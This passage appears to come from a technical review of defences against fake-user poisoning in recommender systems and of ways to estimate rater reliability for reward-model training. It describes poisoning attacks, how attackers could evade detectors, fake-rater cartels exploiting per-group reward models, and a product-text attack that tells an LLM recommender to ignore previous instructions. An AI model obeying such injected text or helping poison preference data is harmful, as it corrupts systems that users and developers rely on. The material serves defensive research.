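In the experiments on GraphRfi, PDR gave the missed fakes high fraud scores, which supports the explanation of why it works. The results also show that PDR withstands MetaC better than GraphRfi does. However, MetaC was optimised against GraphRfi or plain matrix factorisation, and no version optimised against PDR is reported. An attacker who knew about PDR could try to keep the fakes' posteriors low until the priors had settled.

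Lai and colleagues also tried removing the fake users that the platform had caught. This sometimes made GraphRfi perform worse than keeping them. The caught users are the detector's only labelled examples of the new attack, so deleting them removes evidence that could help it find the other fake users. A platform can keep these accounts in the detector's training data and still give their ratings almost no weight.

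### Detectors trained on known attacks

*Anti-FakeU* (2023) also trains a detector jointly with a recommender, but is designed for recommenders built on graph networks. In these recommenders, linked users and products exchange information, which according to the paper spreads a fake user's influence quickly. The detector uses a graph that links users to one another, which can reveal groups of accounts that behave alike even when each looks ordinary by itself.

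Later tests of Anti-FakeU produced mixed results. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-GRS*, tested it against twelve published attacks. On the DouBan dataset, it removed all the promoted products from users' top fifty for five of the attacks, but had almost no effect on several other attacks. They attribute this to its dependence on the attacks its designers anticipated. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, report F1 scores of up to 0.83 on random attacks and about 0.70 on profiles written by a language-model agent. Their description of Anti-FakeU mentions simple statistics about neighbouring accounts, but the original uses a trained graph network, so they may have tested a simpler version.

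Mu and colleagues also trained a recommender on data poisoned by nine different attacks and recorded how well it fitted fake and genuine users. Under every attack, the loss on fake users fell faster than the loss on genuine ones in early training, which undermines the case for using residuals at all. For one attack, they ranked users by loss after five passes through the data. The 0.5% with the lowest loss were all fake, as were 98% of the lowest 1%.

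They suspect that the fakes are easy to learn because they are few and similar in structure. If dozens of accounts promote the same products, a model can learn the campaign as one strong pattern, whereas genuine tastes vary. This recommender learned from users' choices rather than star ratings, so its loss isn't quite the same as the residual in GraphRfi, but the result still contradicts the assumption that fraudsters are harder to predict. GraphRfi's detector could learn from labelled examples that fakes have smaller errors, but a fixed rule that treats large errors as a sign of fraud would favour a coordinated group of fakes over honest users.

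Trust-GRS uses the reversal and needs no fraud labels. It treats the 0.5% of users with the lowest early loss as likely fakes, looks for products that many of them chose, and then treats every user who chose those products as suspect. With this method, no promoted products appeared in the top fifty under any of the twelve attacks. Most of the attacks were weak in this setting, though. On DouBan, without any defence, they reached less than 0.3% of users' lists. On recommenders more vulnerable to attack, exposure reached about 9.5%, and Trust-GRS still cut it to zero for the two attacks tested there.

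The method starts from the assumption that the easiest users to fit are fake. An attacker who knew this could vary the fake accounts' filler choices so that the model learns to fit them more slowly. Mu and colleagues seem aware of this possibility, since they propose future work on making attacks stealthier by smoothing away the differences between real and fake data.

### New attacks and attackers who adapt

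Several recent papers test a defence on unfamiliar attacks, but not on an attacker who has studied the defence. TH-GNN, for example, combines review text, the links between users and products, and the timing of reviews. It reaches an average F1 of 0.87 across five attack families, and 0.825 on the agent-written profiles. One of the families optimises its ratings against a substitute graph network, which makes it a tougher test than random ratings, but the attacker doesn't target TH-GNN itself. TH-GNN relies partly on fake reviews arriving in bursts, so an attacker could weaken that signal by spreading them out.

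*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of manipulation, in which a seller rewrites a product's title or description to influence a recommender based on a language model. The detector, also a language model, receives the correct answer after each training decision and revises its written rules if it was wrong. After training on six attacks, it caught every case of a seventh with almost no false alarms. But the seventh attack was designed to fool recommenders, and the published example contains long rows of exclamation marks and an order to ignore previous instructions. Subtler edits were harder to catch. When the six familiar attacks were used on new texts, the detector found 88% of the manipulated texts for Amazon products but only 68% for Yelp businesses, and word substitutions were the hardest to detect.

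*Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies fake profiles that closely imitate genuine users. It reports detection rates 12.34% higher on average than those of existing methods, with 2.75% fewer false alarms. Hidden attacks are a harder test, but an attack that older detectors miss can still be easy for a new one to detect. *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (2026), by the same researchers, observes that the field has not yet systematically matched defences to the characteristics of attacks.

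### Robustness without a fraud score

Some defences don't judge whether accounts are fake, so they can't mislabel them. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) uses how closely the recommender fits each user to estimate how vulnerable that user is to an attack, and adjusts the amount of disturbance it adds during training accordingly. The aim is for recommendations to change little when someone tampers with the data. In *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*, Long, Chen and Chen object that this strategy is static and leaves models open to attackers who adapt.

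Yan and Van Roy prove a stronger result, which covers adaptive attackers. Their limit on average distortion for mixture-type recommenders holds even if the attackers coordinate and know the algorithm and every honest rating. The attackers can add profiles up to the assumed share, but cannot change the customer's own ratings.

Merely comparing customers with similar users isn't enough. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which half of all profiles are fake. Each fake copies an honest profile and fills in its gaps with false ratings. A simple nearest-neighbour recommender, which averages the ratings of the most similar profiles, keeps picking up the copies however many products the customer rates. Its typical distortion stays at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the mixture type, the corresponding limit is

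√( ln(1/(1 − f)) / 2n )

with f again the manipulated share and n the number of products rated. With half the data manipulated, the limit is 0.09 after 40 ratings and 0.06 after 100.

They checked this on Netflix data with 4,000 honest users and up to 4,000 fakes that promoted half of the films. Two robust recommenders stayed below the limit, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it. The researchers describe their recommenders' accuracy as reasonable but not competitive with Netflix's own system, which they had not tried to match. Because the limit is only an average, MetaC's five targets could still move a long way.

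## Checking what the preference labels can reveal about each rater

GraphRfi used each user's rating history, a record of their behaviour on the site, and thousands of accounts that already had fraud labels. Preference datasets rarely include all of this, and many do not record which rater gave which label. Anyone who wants to apply the method to preference data should first check whether the data identify each rater, how many labels each rater gives, whether different raters judge the same pairs, what the data record about raters' behaviour, and whether any raters are already known to be corrupt.

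### What preference datasets record

Many public datasets fail the first check. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, note that datasets for studying diverse preferences typically lack rater identifiers on items that several people judged, partly because repeated labelling is expensive. Without identifiers, a model can estimate reliability only for the whole pool. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, handle one such dataset by treating all labels as coming from a single virtual rater, whose reliability is the average across the real raters. Nine raters who are right 90% of the time and one who is right 10% of the time then become one rater who is right 82% of the time, which is the correct average but can't be used to identify the unreliable rater.

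MultiPref and PRISM are two datasets that do keep raters' identities. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), 227 crowdworkers labelled MultiPref, and each pair of responses has four labels. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, who wrote their own prompts and scored the responses on a slider. The table compares both datasets with the Yelp data used for GraphRfi's results. The figures per rater are averages.

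| Check | Yelp ratings | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 32,393 accounts | 227 raters | 1,500 raters with pseudonymous IDs |
| Judgements per rater | 9 ratings | about 180 comparisons | 18 rated turns (46 scored responses) |
| Shared items | many users rate the same business | four raters per pair | none, since raters write their own prompts |
| Behaviour and background | review text, dates, readers' votes | response times, expertise, written reasons | demographics, stated values, written feedback |
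| Raters known to be corrupt | about 30%, according to Yelp's filter | none identified | none identified |

MultiPref compares well with Yelp on the number of judgements, and PRISM's weakness is its lack of shared items. Community Alignment, the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), falls between them. Its median rater completed 26 conversations, against 6 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. A dataset's total size is a poor guide to how much each person labelled or how many items raters share. *PLURAL* (2026), another multi-country dataset, has 18,096 rows for India, against 53,988 usable Indian rows in Community Alignment, but neither number shows how many labels each person gave.

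Shared pairs let a builder compare raters with one another, and not only with a model that learned from them. (A later section covers whether reliability can be identified without shared pairs.) *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many open datasets have diverse raters who each judge a different set of responses. Other datasets start with shared pairs but lose much of the evidence in cleaning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. This is a sensible way to make clean training data, but it removes most of what a reliability estimate needs. A builder who buys labels from a vendor should therefore ask for the raw ones.

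Behavioural data also reveal less here than on a shopping site. Shoppers choose which products to review and when, so a campaign may show up as a burst of reviews, whereas crowdworkers usually judge whatever the platform assigns them. Response time could be used instead. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on MultiPref as a sign of how strongly a rater prefers one response. They ranked each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trained a reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. This didn't help, possibly because the recorded times include extra questions and written justifications. Agreement among the four raters was a much better signal, and improved the reward model's score on an outside benchmark by three percentage points. But the experiment tested response time only as a sign of preference strength, so it might still expose someone who answers faster than anyone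 could read.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the PRISM raters to talk to four models side by side. They recorded which model each person spoke to first and how much the person typed to each one. These signals matched the person's stated favourite only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two explicit measures, ratings and the price people said they would pay, agreed on the favourite 72% of the time. A defence that used attention or engagement to check whether labels were sincere would therefore raise many false alarms.

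The lack of identified corrupt raters, shown in the last row of the table, may be the biggest obstacle. Without these examples, a builder can't train a detector like GraphRfi's, and can measure how well any other kind works only by planting corrupt raters in the data.

### How many labels it takes to judge a rater

Suppose that careful raters agree with the correct label 75% of the time and random raters 50% of the time. After n labels, a random rater's observed agreement has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). The 25-point gap equals two standard errors when n is 16. In general,

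n = 4p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the agreement rate of the worse rater and d is the gap. Telling 75% from 65% takes 4 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.1² ≈ 90 labels.

These are minimum figures. With 16 labels and a cut-off at 75%, a random rater seldom passes, but a careful rater fails about half the time. Placing the cut-off two standard errors from both raters' expected rates requires about 56 labels in the easy case and 330 in the hard one. The number of raters also matters, because even if all 227 MultiPref raters were equally good, about five would fall two standard errors below the average by chance.

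The calculation also assumes that someone has the correct labels, but a builder usually has only other raters, who also make mistakes. Two independent raters who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²), while a random rater agrees with either of them on 50%. That gap is half what it would be with correct labels, so detecting it takes four times as many labels, or 64. A majority vote of three such raters is a better reference because it is right 84% of the time. It reduces the number of labels needed to about 34 for spotting a random rater and about 200 for telling a 75% rater from a 65% one. The average MultiPref rater gave about 180 labels, which is enough to detect random clicking but not quite enough to separate mediocre raters from good ones.

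PRISM's 18 rated turns barely pass the most lenient test. About 13 of them compare two responses from the same model, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found are more alike and receive closer scores than responses from different models. Large totals can also be misleading. PRISM-X contains more than 67,000 judgements, about 128 per person, but each person took part in only four trials and judged the same conversations in several ways.

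Recruiting more raters doesn't solve the problem unless each gives enough labels. Ibrahim and colleagues discuss the Dawid–Skene model, a standard method that estimates how often each rater confuses one answer with another. The number of labels it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of raters. Spreading a fixed number of labels over twice as many raters leaves half as much evidence about each.

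A rater who matches an outside standard on 75% of pairs is hardly suspicious, because honest people are not very consistent even with themselves. In PRISM-X, participants both ranked and rated the same four conversations. Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that participants had the same favourite in both 68.8% of the time. The overall similarity of the two orderings implies that about 78% of pairs were in the same order in both.

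### One score for everyone

Unlike a recommender, a reward model usually has no vector for each person, so an honest minority's taste shows up as residual.

Suppose that on a certain kind of pair, 70% of raters always choose the concise answer and 30% always choose the detailed one. The best single fit gives the concise answer a 70% chance, which takes a lead of 0.85 points. Each majority label then has a residual of 0.30, and each minority label a residual of 0.70. Joint learning treats the larger residuals as a sign of unreliability:

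| Weight of each minority rater | Fitted chance of "concise" | Residual of a minority label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 |

Each time the method gives the minority raters less weight, they look less reliable, even though nobody has labelled carelessly. The final reward model is also far too confident that people want concise answers.

Because the preference model uses a single score for all raters, it can't fit a private vector to explain the labels of a lone rater who reverses them all, so that rater's residual stays large. In this respect, the method should work better on preference labels than on product ratings.

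A designer could restore each rater's missing vector. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained one language model directly on PRISM's preferences with a short learned code for each rater, and another on everyone's labels pooled, without the codes. In blind tests, the same people chose the personalised model's opening response 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, where chance would give 25%. After full conversations, the personalised model's average rating was only about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. People's tastes may differ less than expected, or PRISM may have too few labels per person for a model to learn them. The pooled model may also have learned some individual taste indirectly, since people with different preferences tend to ask different things. Whichever explanation is right, personal vectors learned from this amount of data probably wouldn't remove much of the honest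 raters' residual.

### How often honest raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another dataset with several raters per pair. They counted raters as diverging on a pair if they chose different responses and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. At least one rater on each side had a strong preference on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

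The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why raters had disagreed. The most common cause was answer length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Many others came from formatting, or from responses based on different readings of a vague prompt. Mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, contributed to only 14% and 24%. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. The exact shares are uncertain, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately when they coded the same examples. A disagreement can also have several causes, so a difference in taste doesn't rule out carelessness. Still, the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a dissenting label is usually an error.

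The problem can be worse for people whose preferences differ from a typical rater's. In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Other things being equal, about 71% of people would choose a response 200 characters longer than its rival. A reward model that learned this pattern would have large residuals for anyone who reliably preferred short answers.

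A builder who knew which pairs were matters of taste could hold dissent on those pairs less strongly against a rater. An ordinary reward model does not identify them reliably. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that it separated the two responses in a contentious pair about as decisively as those in a pair on which everyone agreed. Using small score gaps to identify contentious pairs in MultiPref gave an AUC of 0.46 for a model that learned from majority votes and 0.44 for one that learned from every label, both slightly worse than guessing.

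A model that predicts an average and a spread for each response worked better. A response that some people love and others hate gets a wide spread. This model chose the preferred response as accurately as the ordinary one, and its AUC on MultiPref improved to 0.62, though it would still misjudge many pairs. A more direct check is to see what a suspect's dissenting labels have in common. A careless rater's errors should be scattered, whereas a person who dislikes long answers will dissent mainly when most raters prefer the longer one.

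### Separating a minority from noise

Another way to recognise honest dissenters is to check whether they agree with one another. Chhan and colleagues do this with a method called the Spectral Meta-Learner, which needs no reward model, so a reward model's mistakes can't affect its estimates of the raters.

Write each label as +1 or −1, depending on which response the rater chose. If raters make independent mistakes, and each response is equally likely to be the better one, then the average product of two raters' labels is

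(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of pairs that each rater gets right. For raters who are right 90% and 80% of the time, the product averages 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For a 90% rater and a random one it averages zero, and for a 90% rater and one who is right only 10% of the time it averages −0.64.

The method puts these averages for all pairs of raters into a matrix and computes its leading eigenvector. This amounts to finding one number per rater so that the product of any two raters' numbers is as close as possible to their observed average. Accurate raters get large positive numbers, random raters get numbers near zero, and opposed raters get negative ones. The method then uses these numbers as voting weights. Reversing every sign would fit the matrix equally well, so the method also has to assume that most raters share the intended goal.

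Chhan and colleagues first tried this on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters whose error rates lay mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when the raters differed more in accuracy.

They then tested whether the weights could reveal a minority among the raters. Eleven simulated raters judged a hopping robot by its forward speed, and four judged it by the height of its jumps. Early in the robot's training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of a line near zero. Later the robot learned to run and jump well at the same time, so the groups preferred the same behaviour and their weights no longer separated. Only pairs on which the groups disagree can reveal that there are two groups, so a builder should deliberately include some.

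With 110 raters in the majority and 40 in the minority, a standard clustering method found two groups in the early data, although the number of groups was not set in advance. Combining the labels within each group then recovered that group's true preferences, with errors of about 1% for the minority and none for the majority.

These crowds contained the two groups but no separate set of random raters, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method can separate a minority from a majority than that it can separate a minority from noise. It should also be able to do the latter, because two random raters agree only half the time, while two people with the same unusual taste agree much more often. But comparing raters this way takes many shared pairs, and the published method requires every rater to judge every pair. In MultiPref, two raters have only two or three pairs in common on average.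 To use the method, a builder would probably need to set aside a few dozen pairs for everyone to label.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

A designer who knows the groups could train a reward model for each. In the earlier example, people who like detailed answers would no longer have large residuals, because their group's model would predict their choices. The majority's model would improve too, because it would no longer be fitted to opposite tastes.

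The same repair could protect a coordinated group of corrupt raters. In work on combining classifiers, the inventors of the Spectral Meta-Learner studied cartels, which they defined as small groups that try to steer the result away from the truth, and proved that the weights can expose one. Chhan and colleagues redefine a cartel as a minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's, for example because its members have different goals. The mathematics stays the same, because honest people with an unusual taste can produce the same pattern of labels as paid liars following shared instructions.

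Suppose the 40 minority raters are fake accounts that follow a common script. Under a single reward model, their labels have large residuals, so joint learning reduces their weight. If they have their own reward model, it can predict their labels easily, and a rule based on residuals would rate them as highly reliable. Their influence then depends on how the designer combines the groups. In a simple pool, 40 of 150 raters have 27% of the influence, but if each group's reward model counts equally, they have half. A smaller group of fake accounts would also get half, provided it was large enough for the clustering to detect. Some methods for diverse preferences try to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied person or group, which could give fake accounts even more control.

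A ring of fake accounts does less damage if each group's reward model shapes only the responses that its own members receive, because the ring then mostly corrupts its own service. When one system must serve everybody, it is safer to define groups by information from outside the labels, such as a verified country of residence. *PLURAL* uses country-specific adaptors, small additions to a model that adjust it to one country's preferences. Accounts can't become a national group just by labelling alike, although they could still lie about where they live. This approach needs enough honest raters in each group, and *PLURAL* treats PRISM as too small and too heavily Western for the purpose.

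### Labels from ordinary users

Some chat services occasionally show a user two responses and ask which is better. These labels are plentiful, and the users understand their own questions. But most of the checks above don't work on these labels, because every user writes different prompts, nobody else judges the same pair, and the service cannot easily insert test questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to generate the two responses with different models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average. An attentive user should then choose A more often than a careless one does. If p(x) is the share of people who would prefer A's response to prompt x, they assume that user j chooses A with probability

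½ + η_j (p(x) − ½)

where η_j measures attentiveness and runs from 0, for random clicking, to 1. If attentive people prefer A 74% of the time on average, a user with η = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time and a random clicker 50%. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's η and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users. The service then trains only on labels from the more attentive ones.

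By the earlier formula, telling a fully attentive user from a random clicker takes about 17 labels when attentive people prefer A 74% of the time, and only about 4 when they prefer it 98% of the time. If the models are equally good, no number of labels is enough.

Cai and Li tested the method with 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and a coin flip supplied the careless ones. They trained a language model on all the labels, on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and on a selection made with the users' true attentiveness. The figures show how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model:

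| How often attentive users prefer A | All labels | Estimated attentiveness | True attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering recovered more than half of the possible improvement when the two models differed in quality, but none when they were equally good. The simulated users matched the formula's assumptions exactly, so real users would probably be harder to sort.

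A low rate of choosing A can have several causes. A user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive on questions where A wins only 60% of the time, or barely attentive on questions where A always wins. Cai and Li assume that A's average advantage is the same for every user, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels. A small error in that estimate does little harm if the service only ranks its users, because it shifts everyone's score in the same direction. It is more serious if A's advantage differs between users. If A wins 74% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on one person's questions, that person's estimated attentiveness would be about 0.4 even if they read every answer carefully. Cai and Li suggest addressing this by grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

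The scale also can't distinguish hostile users from very careless ones, because η can't fall below zero. If someone deliberately chose the worse response, the filter would remove their labels but couldn't use the reversed information in them. It would also remove the labels of honest users who happened to prefer B's style. Because the method only counts how often each user chooses A, an attacker could pass as attentive by choosing A most of the time and lying on a few selected prompts.

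## Fitting a reward model and rater reliabilities together

Estimating people's reliability without an answer key is an older problem than detecting fake product ratings. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may never be known. Their algorithm starts with rough estimates of each observer's error rates and uses them to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be true. It then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

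Suppose three raters, currently estimated to be right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, compare responses a and b. The first chooses a and the other two choose b. If a is better, the chance of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If b is better, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The algorithm therefore estimates a 72% chance that a is better, even though most raters chose b. When it updates the raters' reliabilities, it credits the first with 0.72 of a correct label on this pair and the other two with 0.28 each. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if raters make mistakes independently, which Ibrahim and colleagues identify as the model's key assumption.

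This algorithm is not well suited to preference data because it needs several raters on each pair and judges only the pairs people have labelled, whereas a developer wants scores for new responses. A reward model can solve both problems. It can score new responses, and its prediction for a pair takes the place of the other raters' votes, so even a pair with one label provides evidence about that rater's reliability. Ibrahim and colleagues call fitting the reward model and rater reliabilities together end-to-end learning, as opposed to cleaning the labels first and training on the result.

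### Raters who reverse labels at a fixed rate

The simplest way to add a rater to the Bradley–Terry formula is to suppose that each person reports the true preference with some fixed probability and its reverse otherwise. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) did this in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, with an algorithm called Crowd-BT. If Δr is the score of response a minus the score of response b, then

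P(rater k chooses a) = η_k · σ(Δr) + (1 − η_k) · σ(−Δr)

A careful rater has η near 1, one who clicks at random has η = ½, and one who reverses every label has η = 0. As with the reliability of a single comparison, labels have no effect when η = ½ and count in reverse when η = 0.

Crowd-BT learns one score for each item on a fixed list. Cao and colleagues put a language model in place of the list. Their method, RE-PO, trains the model directly on preference labels, and the implied score of a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The rater part is the same as in Crowd-BT, and the fitting follows Dawid and Skene. For each label, let p be the probability that the current model gives to the choice the rater reported. The probability that the label is correct is then

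w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

RE-PO trains on the reported choice with weight w and on the opposite choice with weight 1 − w. Each rater's new η is the average of w over that rater's labels.

To see the loop at work, fix the model so that it gives one response in every pair an 80% chance, and start a rater at η = 0.7. A label that agrees with the model gets w = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) = 0.903. A label that disagrees gets w = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.368. If the rater agrees on 6 of 10 labels, the average is 0.689. If the rater agrees on only 3 of 10, it is 0.529, and the next update brings it down to 0.399:

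| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η of a rater who agrees on 6 of 10 | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.668 | 0.667 |
| η of a rater who agrees on 3 of 10 | 0.700 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.317 | 0.237 | 0.193 | 0.167 |

The limits follow from the 80%, though they look generous to the first rater and harsh to the second. Because the responses are fairly close, even a perfect rater should agree with the model on only 8 of these 10 pairs, and a perfect liar should agree on 2. A rater with 6 agreements is therefore two thirds of the way from the liar to the perfect rater. Dawid and Skene called their procedure "slow but sure", and the second rater needs several updates to get near the limit.

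The difference w − p measures how hard a label pulls the score gap in its own favour. Under plain Bradley–Terry training, a label that contradicts the model here pulls with a force of 0.8. At η = 0.7 the pull is 0.368 − 0.2 = 0.168, about a fifth as strong. As long as η is above ½, w is larger than p, so even a label that is probably wrong still pulls weakly in its own direction. Cao and colleagues describe a label with a low w as one that turns training towards the opposite preference, but this happens only when η is below ½. At η = 0.399, both kinds of label from the second rater push the scores away from the rater's choice.

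Starting every rater at exactly η = 1 or η = ½ would disable RE-PO's loop. Chen and colleagues suggest starting everyone at η = 1 and fitting the scores first, which is safe in Crowd-BT because it updates η with a form of Newton's method. In RE-PO's update, η = 1 makes every w equal to 1, so the average stays at 1. If everyone starts at ½, w equals p and the labels have no effect on the model. RE-PO starts at 0.9 in its main experiments.

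Crowd-BT is also said to need known answers to start from. Shejole and colleagues list this as a drawback, but Chen and colleagues recommend using known answers only for crowds in which spammers and malicious raters are common.

Cao and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, repeated updates reach a rater's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right. An overconfident model makes good raters look less reliable than they are. If the true chance on each pair is 80% but the model puts it at 95%, a perfect rater agrees with the model only 80% of the time, and the estimated η settles at 0.83. An underconfident model can hide a mediocre rater's errors. If it puts the same 80% chance at 65%, a rater whose true η is 0.8 agrees on 68% of pairs. That is above the 65% the model predicts for a perfect rater,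 so the estimated η goes to 1.

### Raters who follow the scores to different degrees

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, start from a different picture of why people err. A rater forms an impression of each response, equal to its true score plus some random error, and chooses the one with the better impression. Raters differ in how large their errors are. With the usual choice of error distribution, this leads to the signed-trust model:

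P(rater k chooses a) = σ(α_k · Δr)

A large positive α means small errors, and α = 0 means the scores have no effect on the choice. Jin and colleagues assume that raters who want the worse response to win rank by the scores with their signs reversed, which is the same as making α negative.

The two models can describe the same rater quite differently. Take one rater with η = 0.8 and another with α = 0.5. They choose the better response equally often when it leads by two points, but not when the lead is large:

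| Lead of the better response | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing it, η = 0.8 | 57% | 73% | 80% |
| Chance of choosing it, α = 0.5 | 56% | 73% | 95% |
| Pull of a label for the worse response, η = 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Pull of a label for the worse response, α = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The flip-probability model allows for mistaken and dishonest labels even on obvious pairs, so if one answer's score leads by six points, a label preferring the other answer has almost no effect. In the signed-trust model such a label has a low probability, so it changes the scores a lot. The flip-probability model is safer if the lead is right. But if the lead is wrong, for example because the reward model has learned to score longer answers much higher, honest corrections have almost no effect in the flip-probability model.

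Jin and colleagues object that flipping finished choices departs from the idea of noisy impressions and does not extend easily to rankings of three or more items. For pairwise labels, the raters' behaviour is a better basis for choosing between the two approaches. A builder can sort the labels by how far apart the model scores the two responses, then plot how often raters contradict the model. If the rate falls towards zero on the pairs with the largest gaps, signed trust is the better description. If it levels off at 5% or 10%, people are misclicking or lying at a fairly constant rate.

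Both parts of the signed-trust model learn from the same residual. Let y be 1 if the rater chose a and 0 if the rater chose b. For each label, the slopes of the loss are

for the rater's trust: [σ(αΔr) − y] · Δr

for the score gap: α · [σ(αΔr) − y]

and training moves each quantity against its slope. Suppose a leads by two points and a rater with α = 1 chooses b. The residual is 0.88, so the push on the rater's trust is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, downwards. The same mistake on a lead of half a point gives a push of 0.31, and on a lead of four points 3.93. The model therefore judges raters mainly on the pairs it considers easy, and a tie reveals nothing about anyone.

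Suppose a different rater, with α = −1, also chooses b. The model gave that choice a high probability, so the residual is only 0.12. Multiplying it by α gives −0.12, so training widens the lead of a, the response this rater rejected. Hosseini and colleagues show that, if the scores are right and held fixed, the average update raises trust in reliable raters, lowers trust in opposed raters until it is negative, and moves trust in random raters towards zero.

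### Why these models need no fraud labels

Without fraud labels, GraphRfi could reach a perfect loss by setting every user's weight to zero. In the models above, ignoring a rater (α = 0 or η = ½) gives each of that rater's labels a probability of 50%, and so a loss of log 2 = 0.69 per label. For a rater who reverses the true order on pairs with a two-point lead, the average loss per label is 1.89 at α = 1, 0.69 at α = 0, and 0.37 at α = −1. Training can therefore reduce the loss further by moving α below zero and inverting the rater, because consistently reversed labels are easier to predict than random ones. GraphRfi's weight cannot go below zero, so it can at most remove a user who always lies from the rating loss.

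This means a builder doesn't need to find known fraudsters. But GraphRfi's fraud labels also identified which users were fraudulent. Here the fit is equally good if every score and every α changes sign, so choosing the correct sign requires information from outside the likelihood. GraphRfi's detector also used behavioural data, whereas these models have only the residual.

Inversion also makes it more harmful to misjudge a rater. Suppose an honest person shares the majority's taste on half of the pairs and has the opposite taste on the other half. If the model's probability is 80% throughout, this person agrees with it on half of all pairs, so η settles at ½ and even the labels that match the majority's taste have no effect on training. If the person's taste differs on more than half of the pairs, training reverses the person's labels, which could not happen with a weight between 0 and 1.

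### Three ways of running the updates

The algorithm of Shejole and colleagues, BoRaEM, fits the signed-trust model without choosing a step size. The logistic curve makes exact solutions impossible, so each round replaces it with a quadratic curve that touches it at the current estimates (the technique goes by the name of Pólya-Gamma augmentation). Each label gets a number κ = tanh(z/2) / 2z, where z is the rater's current trust times the chosen item's lead. If d is that lead under the current scores, negative when the rater chose the lower-scoring item, the best trust value is

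α = Σ d / (2 Σ κd²), summed over the rater's labels

The same two raters as before label pairs where a fully trusted rater would choose the leading item 80% of the time. BoRaEM starts every rater at a reliability of 0.8. For the rater who agrees on 3 of 10 labels, one application of the formula gives −0.64, close to the eventual −0.61, so the inversion happens immediately. For the rater who agrees on 6 of 10, it gives 0.32, and the limit is 0.29. Shejole and colleagues also add a constant to the denominator that pulls the reliabilities of raters with few labels towards zero. At its default strength, the first rater gets −0.52 instead of −0.64 with ten labels, and would get −0.62 with 30 agreements out of 100.

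With the trust values fixed, the best scores solve a system of linear equations with one unknown per item. On about 250,000 comparisons of faces, BoRaEM took 6.6 seconds, while gradient descent on the same likelihood took 83. The scores start at zero, and the published pseudocode updates trust first. With every lead at zero and the added constant in place, the formula would set everyone's trust to zero, and the scores would then stay at zero. A reimplementation should therefore solve for the scores first.

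BoRaEM has no network that takes text as input, so it cannot score a new response until someone compares that response with another. Shejole and colleagues leave a version for reward models to future work. BoRaEM can still be used to check raters who have labelled a common set of responses.

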